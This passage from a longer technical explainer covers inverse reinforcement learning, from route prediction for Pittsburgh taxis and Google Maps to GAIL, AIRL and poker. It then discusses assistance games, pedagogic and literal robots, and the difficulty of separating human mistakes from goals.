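Suppose each path has a total reward of −10, with −4 on the shared stretch and −6 on each branch after the fork. The backward pass gives the fork a weight of 2e⁻⁶, since two branches lead from there to B. At A, path 3 has a weight of e⁻¹⁰ and the shared stretch has e⁻⁴ · 2e⁻⁶ = 2e⁻¹⁰. The model therefore takes path 3 a third of the time and the shared stretch two thirds of the time, so each of the three paths has a probability of one third.

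The action model compares actions only by the best total available after each one. From A, both actions lead to a best total of −10, so each gets 50 percent. Paths 1 and 2 begin with the same action and split its 50 percent equally at the fork, so they get 25 percent each, while path 3 gets 50 percent. On the way back from B, where the three paths start out separately, the model gives each one third. The driver's preferences are the same in both directions, but the predictions depend on where the roads branch. In some road networks, the path with the highest reward isn't the most probable one.

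Counting every path separately can also give poor predictions. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would consider them one route, so the better prediction would be 25 percent for each of them and 50 percent for the third path.

The path formula is exact only when each action always has the same outcome in a given situation, which is nearly true of turns on a road map. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probabilities of the random outcomes along it. This approximation assumes that chance has little effect on behavior. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices, and the methods for simulated walkers build on this version.

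### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The first large test used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours across 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues matched the records to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them, then split the records into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent of the trips for being too short, too noisy or too roundabout. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

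The researchers described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Each destination defines a slightly different decision problem, but the researchers assumed that the drivers' weights stay the same for every destination, so all trips could help determine a single set of weights. To save time, they compared each demonstrated route only with other reasonably good routes.

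Given the start and end of each test trip, every model had to predict the route:

| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action model, best route under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
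| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-margin method, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route clearly beats all others. It suits consistent drivers. The two noisy models did better, and the difference between them was small compared with their lead over the fastest route. But the path model was much better at estimating how likely a route was, on average giving the true route almost three times the probability that the action model did.

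On nearly half of the trips, even the best model's route differed from the driver's over more than a tenth of the distance. Some of this error is unavoidable when one set of weights has to represent 25 drivers. For example, the model can't distinguish two drivers with firm but opposite preferences about bridges from one driver with no consistent preference.

The learned weights were easy to interpret. Converted into seconds, they gave a penalty for each type of turn and for a mile on each type of road, plus 1.4 seconds for every new road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short streets. Because the model gives probabilities, it can also infer the likely destination of a half-finished trip. A navigation system could then warn a driver about a traffic jam ahead without asking where she is going.

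### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied the same family of methods to a road network with 200 million states. The demonstrations were the 110 million trips already mentioned, from people using the app's navigation.

Learning a reward was more practical than learning a policy because a policy would need a separate set of choices for each of 200 million possible destinations, whereas one reward per road segment works for all of them. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google can compute these rewards once, store them, and use an ordinary route-finding program to search for the best path whenever someone asks for directions.

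Maximum-entropy learning was slow at this scale and sometimes failed. It can fail when the penalty for each segment is too low, because long routes outnumber short ones and their combined weight then grows without limit. If every junction offered three ways onward, for instance, each extra segment would triple the number of routes, so the penalty per segment would have to exceed log 3, about 1.1 points, to keep the total finite.

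Barnes and colleagues found that the three main methods differ only in how far ahead the driver considers alternatives. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, makes this distance an adjustable number, H. It assumes that the driver weighs up all possible routes for the next H segments and follows the single best route after that. The algorithm becomes the maximum-margin method with H = 0, Bayesian IRL's action model with H = 1, and maximum entropy with no limit on H. The best setting was H = 10, which trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, carefully for the near future and roughly beyond it.

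They compared the methods in nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Syracuse, by the percentage of car trips for which each method predicted the exact route. The simple reward was a weighted sum of road features. The rich reward added a neural network and a separate adjustable number for every road segment.

| Method | Simple reward | Rich reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
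| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian (action model) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy (path model) | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Adjustable horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The three noisy models performed almost equally well. The adjustable horizon model beat maximum entropy by 0.23 percentage points (p = 0.051). The richer reward improved each model by almost five points, so the main limitation had been the list of features rather than the theory of how drivers make mistakes.

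The improvement of 16 to 24 percent is relative to the route planner with hand-tuned penalties. For cars worldwide, the share of exactly matched routes rose from about 43 to 50 percent. For mopeds and scooters, it rose from about 45 to 56 percent, but this figure covers only the test cities because there was no worldwide data for them. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

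The demonstrations partly depend on the system that learns from them. People using navigation often follow the suggested route, so some trips probably show what Google Maps recommended rather than what the driver would have chosen.

One of the largest corrections was on a road in Nottingham, England. Google's data marked the road as private because it has a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Local drivers knew that the gate is almost never closed and kept using the road, and the model learned to give that segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, Washington, it learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly marked as drivable. The model could record what the Nottingham drivers knew about the gate only as a preference for the road. This works well for finding routes today, but if the owner started locking the gate, the stored reward would keep sending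 people there until new trips corrected it.

### Simulated walkers: matching behavior with a classifier

Road maps are an unusually easy case because they show where every turn leads, so the learner can compute the best route quickly. For a simulated walking robot, the learner isn't given the mechanics, and finding the best policy for one reward may take millions of steps of practice. Most IRL algorithms have to repeat this search every time they adjust the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner that only has to imitate should infer a reward at all.

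Their answer uses a policy's occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. These numbers are feature expectations with one feature for every state-action pair, and they determine the policy. If the policy passes a junction 10 times and turns left 7 times, it turns left with probability 0.7.

Now apply the maximum-entropy principle again. The learner looks for the most random policy that satisfies

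ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state and action,

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. As in the taxi model, each constraint has a multiplier, and these multipliers are the rewards (with the sign reversed, as costs). IRL finds the multipliers, and reinforcement learning on them then finds the policy. Ho and Ermon proved that the result of the two steps together is a policy with the expert's occupancy measure, so a learner can aim for the match directly and skip the reward.

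Matching the expert's state-action distribution exactly makes no sense with a few demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. The learner instead needs a measure of how far its distribution is from the expert's. Ho and Ermon showed that the limits an IRL method places on its rewards determine this measure. If rewards must be weighted sums of listed features, the measure is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations. Ho and Ermon chose limits that allow almost any function of state and action, which makes the measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and a classifier can estimate it.

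The algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats three steps:

1. The learner's policy acts in the simulator and records its states and actions.
2. A neural network, the classifier, trains on these and the expert's records to estimate D(s,a), the probability that a given pair came from the learner.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step to reduce its cost, log D(s,a).

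The best possible classifier outputs D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E). If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29; if it visits the pair a third as often, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The lower cost encourages the learner to do more of what it does less often than the expert.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavior cloning on simulated bodies, where higher scores are better. The experts were programs trained on a known reward, and each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs.

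| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behavior cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Two-legged walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Two-legged walker | 25 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Four-legged ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Four-legged ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
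| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reaching with an arm | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reaching with an arm | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

GAIL reached or nearly reached the expert's level on most of the walking tasks, often with four demonstrations. Matching a fixed list of features worked much worse on the hardest bodies. With four demonstrations, feature matching scored −2,053 on the ant, far below the −70 of a random policy. Cloning did best on the arm, even after a small bonus for randomness improved GAIL's scores there to −32.4 and −5.7.

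The comparison doesn't count the practice GAIL needs. For most of the walking tasks, GAIL used 200 to 1,250 state-action pairs from the expert and 25 million from its own attempts in the simulator (75 million for the humanoid). Ho and Ermon report that this is about as much practice as it took to train the experts from the true reward. Behavior cloning used none. GAIL therefore replaces demonstrations with practice, which is worthwhile in a simulator but not on a real robot that breaks when it falls. Practice also lets GAIL avoid the compounding errors of behavior cloning, because the learner finds out where its own mistakes lead.

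### Keeping a reward for later

GAIL's classifier can't serve as a reward in a new environment. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, so no action scores better than any other. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a usable reward would remain. The experiment with the disabled ant used their method, AIRL.

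AIRL's classifier estimates the probability that the expert produced a given action, and it has a prescribed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which the algorithm already has, so the classifier only has to learn f. When the learner matches the expert, D is one half, so exp(f) equals π(a|s). If f can be any function of state and action, it becomes the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This reward only encourages the learner to do whatever the expert did, so an ant with two disabled legs would be rewarded for trying to move them as before.

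Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms are potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the best policy. During training, h can represent how useful each state is for reaching later rewards in this particular environment, so g can represent the objective. When the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a predictable outcome, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of each state plus a constant. After training, the designer keeps g and discards h. In small random problems with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward was restricted to depend only on the state. On tasks where the environment did not change, AIRL did about as well as GAIL.

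The result also needs a condition on the environment. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they require a chain of such links between any two states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with two dead ends and a middle state that leads to each of the three states with probability one third. All the states are linked, but if chance alone decides which dead end the expert reaches, we can't tell from her behavior which one she prefers.

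Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter condition, but it isn't enough either. It amounts to requiring that the expert's movements never lead into two separate regions she can't leave. If every action led to a state chosen uniformly at random, the environment would meet this condition, but the expert's choices would still reveal nothing about the reward. It is recoverable only if her actions affect where she ends up.

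They also found that soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a bonus for random behavior, helps AIRL imitate better but makes the learned reward less reusable. They proved that the reward then contains an extra term that depends on how random the expert's policy was in the original environment. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that has no such bonus, then using soft actor-critic to train a policy in the new environment.

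Poker is a harder test, because players can't see each other's cards and learn the result only at the end of a hand. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) inferred a reward from over a million recorded decisions in online games of two-player limit Texas hold'em. They trained a new player on that reward and matched the player against a standard program trained only on the money won or lost. With AIRL's reward, the new player lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin.

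For poker, Hybrid-AIRL adds behavior cloning to the policy's training, so the policy learns to match the expert's individual actions as well as to act in ways the classifier rates as expert play. It also adds random noise to some of the policy's actions before they reach the classifier, because a policy that quickly becomes expert-like would otherwise give the classifier too few examples of bad play to learn from. The player trained on the resulting reward won 0.096 big blinds per hand against the same opponent.

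The opponent was a default program from a research toolkit, so this is a long way from expert poker. The tournament also didn't include a player that simply cloned the experts, so it's unclear how much the inferred reward contributed. The records contained no folds, because nobody sees the cards of a player who folds, so the learner had to infer what good players want from only the hands they didn't fold.

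On the mountain-car problem, pictures of the learned rewards show why plain AIRL failed. Its reward favored pushing right almost everywhere, so a car trained on it never learned to rock back and forth. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favored different actions in different places, and the car reached the top. For these simpler tasks, the method can also use the true rewards of the expert's actions where they are available, although IRL is usually meant to infer them. Silue and colleagues let the reward depend on actions as well as states, so they gave up the guarantee that the learned reward would carry over to a new environment.

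## Paperclips and staples: an expert who teaches on purpose

A parent driving with a teenager in the passenger seat may brake early or pick a route with a tricky roundabout in order to teach. Pittsburgh's taxi drivers and the online poker players weren't trying to teach a machine anything. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled deliberate teaching like the parent's as a game between two partners, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Many researchers now call it an assistance game.

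"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two flaws in using plain IRL to build helpful machines. The first is that the robot may adopt the inferred reward as its own. A robot that watches a person in the morning can infer that she wants coffee, but it would then want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of getting the person what she wants, so that watching her only tells it what that is.

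The other flaw is that efficient behavior often teaches poorly. A person who makes coffee quickly has no reason to show where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. A good lesson would include both, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because it assumes the human is simply doing the task well.

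### The rules of the game

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. Each has its own set of actions, and the transition probabilities depend on both players' actions. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants.

The game starts with a random draw of the first state and θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ, but both players see every state and action. Both receive the same reward, so the robot can do well only if the human gets what she wants. Neither the human's teaching nor the robot's learning has to be programmed in, because both raise the shared reward.

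### Two items, then ninety

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the human acts as an ordinary expert and makes whatever is worth most to her right now. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behavior and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its best plan is to act as if θ were 0.25, the average of that range, and make 90 staples.

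Now let θ be 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. The table shows what each of her options leads to.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert chooses to make two staples, which immediately earns her 0.02 more than making one of each. But she then loses 4.10 because the robot mistakes her slight preference for a strong one, so she would do better overall by making one of each.

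Making one of each always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Making staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). The two are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The problem is symmetric in paperclips and staples, so the other boundary is 1 − 41/92 = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between 41/92 and 51/92, she should make one of each.

The robot has no reason to change its replies once it knows she chooses this way. If she makes one of each, θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, which still averages 0.5. If she makes two staples, her preference for staples is still strong enough to justify the robot's reply. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

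Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games, expert demonstration is not the best reply to a robot that expects it. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption behind IRL. But the gain in this example is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69.00 to 69.27, and a robot that could see θ would raise it only to 69.28. Teaching matters in about one case in ten, when the human's preference is weak.

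### Why the robot can forget the history

Cooperative games in which each player has private observations are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information.

To see why, imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. When the human acts, the coordinator works out which values of θ would have produced that action and updates their probabilities. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision maker can't see the whole state. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ.

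There is therefore always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot looks only at the current state and its current belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each value. In the paperclip game, it doesn't matter how the robot came to believe that θ averages 0.25.

The coordinator still has too many rules to choose from. If the human has three actions and θ has six possible values, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Pairing each rule with one of three robot actions gives 2,187 options at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that considers only the robot's three actions. It plans backward from the end of the game, so at each step it already has the robot's reply to everything the human might do. Because the human knows θ, the algorithm can compute her best action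 for each θ directly and discard every other rule. It can also replace her best action with a Boltzmann-rational choice.

One test was a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds to solve the game and the new method took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

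The solutions contained signals that nobody had programmed. In one game the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which only the soup needs. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn rather than prepare bread, which both recipes need. The robot then infers that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

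The solution assumes that the two players have agreed in advance on what doing nothing means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

### Instructive demonstrations

In a larger experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest around a known point on the grid. The robot infers the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, which matches the feature totals of the path it saw.

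A teacher who knows this can choose her path τ to maximize

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along her path, and φ_θ lists the average totals the robot would expect from someone with her reward. The first term is the reward she collects, the second is a penalty for misleading totals, and η sets the penalty's weight.

In one example, the simulated expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that square was. The simulated teacher visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that watched the teacher lost less reward than robots that watched the expert, and inferred weights closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001 for both).

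Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human's choices to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random choices learns nothing from any path, and one that expects perfect choices can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path.

The teacher in this experiment was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned. Real people usually don't.

### Do people teach like this?

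People change their behavior when they know someone will learn from it. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe an experiment in which participants crossed a small grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Participants knew which colors were safe. Some only had to do the task, while others also had to show an observer which tiles were safe.

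According to *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), the experiment had 60 participants, who earned two cents a point. Those in the teaching group also received the points their learner later earned. They more often walked across several safe colors and sometimes looped over safe tiles repeatedly, which would be pointless for someone who only wanted to reach the goal. Ho and Griffiths report that an ordinary IRL program inferred the rewards more accurately from these paths than from the direct ones.

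People also adjust their teaching to the learner. In another study that Ho and Griffiths review, participants gave a beginner a high reward for a fairly good move, but gave a low or even negative reward for the same move to an expert program capable of a better one. A learner will misread such rewards if it treats them as a fixed measure of how good the move was.

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot with 12 people and two virtual cooking robots. Participants were told that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. Ten of the 12 preferred the student, but it did significantly better only in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Because participants were told which robot expected teaching, the pilot can't show that people teach without a prompt, though many said they behaved in much the same way with both.

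### When the robot misjudges its teacher

Milli and Dragan disagree that a robot should expect to be taught just because people teach. They call a human literal if she just pursues her objective, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

Suppose a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is pedagogic,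 is certain that it is forbidden. If she is pedagogic, the literal robot is merely underconfident in a correct conclusion. But if she is literal and happened to take the pavement when grass was allowed, the pedagogic robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in every game where human and robot share a payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are:

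1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof has three steps. The first pair is at least as good as the second because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best reply to a pedagogic human. The second is at least as good as the third because the pedagogic human improves on the literal one when the robot is literal. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best reply to a literal human.

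The ranking alone doesn't establish their conclusion that a literal robot is the safer choice. A designer chooses the robot but not the human, so the choice depends on how much each robot loses when it is wrong about the human. Suppose a pedagogic human earns 10 points with a pedagogic robot and 5 with a literal one, while a literal human earns 4 with a literal robot and 3.9 with a pedagogic one. These scores fit the ranking, but a literal robot loses 5 points with a pedagogic human, while a pedagogic robot loses only 0.1 with a literal human. The designer should then build the pedagogic robot if more than about 2 percent of people are pedagogic.

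Their test on human data is the stronger argument. When they applied both robots to the paths from the grid experiment, the pedagogic robot did much worse than the literal robot with people who were only doing the task, as expected. But it also did no better with people who were trying to teach (slightly worse, though not significantly), even though it used a model of teaching that cognitive scientists had fitted to the same data.

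Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too. A model that fits behavior more closely may not help. Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which one model makes the observed behavior four times as probable as another does, yet is worse at identifying the objectives behind it.

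Malik and colleagues' simulations suggest the same conclusion. The table shows how often the human and robot prepared the right dish in a four-recipe game, for robots that expected a perfectly rational human of one kind or the other.

| Simulated human | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects an ordinary expert |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 97% |
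| Does not teach, makes no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Does not teach, Boltzmann-rational | 36% | 38% |

Success depended heavily on whether the human taught, while whether the robot expected her to teach made hardly any difference. The human's mistakes roughly halved the success rate when she didn't teach but lowered it only slightly when she did. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that it may be better to build robots that people find easy to teach.

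A literal robot can be impossible to correct, however. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a human and a robot take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, the human can place a block on top or at the side. Only the side works for A, but both work for B. Let b be the robot's initial probability for A. A literal human who wants B picks the side half the time, so when a literal robot sees a block at the side, its probability for A becomes

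b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is below one third, this is still below one half, and the robot builds B. A human who wants A can do nothing to stop it, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block on the side to mean A and builds the right shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that whenever each goal can have its own distinguishing action in this way, a single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game. In that round, the robot works out how a literal robot would respond, then how a human would teach that robot, and then its own best reply. They argue that this gives people more control over the robot even if its model of them is inaccurate. But the control only helps people who use it. A person who wants B but happens to put her block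 at the side, without thinking about the robot, will tend to get A.

A robot can also draw out informative behavior from someone who isn't teaching. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) give the example of a person walking through a maze to a target whose location the robot doesn't know. The robot chooses which doors to unlock before she sets out, and each layout makes her route reveal something different. The paper shows that the robot can learn the reward efficiently if its choices change the environment enough.

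### Helping before the goal is clear

Most methods in earlier sections infer a reward and then act on it. In an assistance game, the robot can do both at once. It can start with work that is useful under every likely goal, wait when the next step depends on something it doesn't know, and ask only when the answer would change what it does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

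For years this was hard to test beyond toy problems with about ten possible goals at most. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. Its neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible actions before choosing one.

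The assistant needed a simulated human partner to practice with. Partners trained to maximize reward built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. Partners trained by behavior cloning predicted human actions well, but their errors compounded, and after 20 minutes they had finished 71 percent of a house, compared with 95 percent for real people. The best partner combined cloning with search and finished 91 percent. It was trained on data from five people who built houses both alone and with a human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore didn't have to decide whether people are literal or pedagogic, because the model could learn whatever teaching those five did.

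They compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate, first by predicting what a builder would do next and then by copying an expert human assistant. With the simulated human, the results were:

| Assistant | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, since the imitator had only nine recorded games of expert assistance to copy, while AssistanceZero could practice in simulation. But the assistance game makes that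 practice possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without any training. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list possible meanings of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother of asking.

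In an invented example, a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. The right result is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Asking reveals the right meaning but loses 1 point, so it is worth 9. Acting on the likelier meaning is worth 7 on average, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong result, and doing so deducts only 2 points, acting first is worth 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4, and the assistant should act without asking.

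In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, and didn't adapt to whether a question was worth asking. The users were language models, so the tests don't show how well the method predicts real people's answers.

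*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids inferring goals by training a coding assistant to write only text that is highly predictable from what the person has written so far, then stop. The person skips the boilerplate and makes the design decisions herself. Because the assistant works without a model of her objective, it can't help with the parts that depend on that objective.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied how well a human and an assistant can do if they have to work out a shared code as they go. In each round the human has a new preference and acts, and the assistant responds to her action. Unlike the robot in the paperclip game, this assistant also learns how much reward each round earned. The researchers found efficient algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would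 have earned.

They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The difficulty is the number of possible codes, which reaches ten billion with just ten human actions and ten possible responses to each. This is a worst-case result, and games like the one with the blocks are far easier. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens when the assistant also has private information.

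## An expert who errs or is undecided: separating mistakes from goals

Suppose a person chooses between A and B many times and picks A on 73 percent of occasions. She seems to prefer A and to slip now and then. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, she picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B)))),

where α measures how reliably she picks the better option. If α is 1 and A is worth 1 point more to her than B, the formula gives 73 percent. It also gives 73 percent if α is −1 and B is worth 1 point more. In that case she is anti-rational, which means that she wants B but her way of choosing favors whatever she likes less.

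The methods in earlier sections avoid this problem by assuming that α is positive. This assumption is sensible for most choices, but people sometimes act systematically against their own aims. A smoker who wants to quit may still light a cigarette after every meal. A learner that assumes α is positive will infer that she wants to smoke.

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the general problem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes, and her policy is π = p(R). The learner observes only π and has to infer both p and R.

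Behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the expert's policy π would produce the same behavior under all of them. Watching the expert in a second environment can settle what she wants if the learner knows the planner, but may not help otherwise. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats every reward as if it were its negative. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behavior in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish them.

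An earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), shows how badly a learner could do as a result. The proof uses the reward R with the largest gap between the best and worst possible totals. A policy's loss under R is the best total minus the policy's own total. Its loss under −R is its own total under R minus the worst total, because reversing the reward makes the worst policy the best. The two losses add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is at least half the gap. Since both rewards fit the person's behavior, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest loss possible for any policy.

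### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, its Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that this preference picks out the wrong pairs:

1. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) that explains the behavior can recover the behavior with one short instruction, "apply p to R". So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
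2. A few lines of code turn π into a pair that explains nothing. The reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
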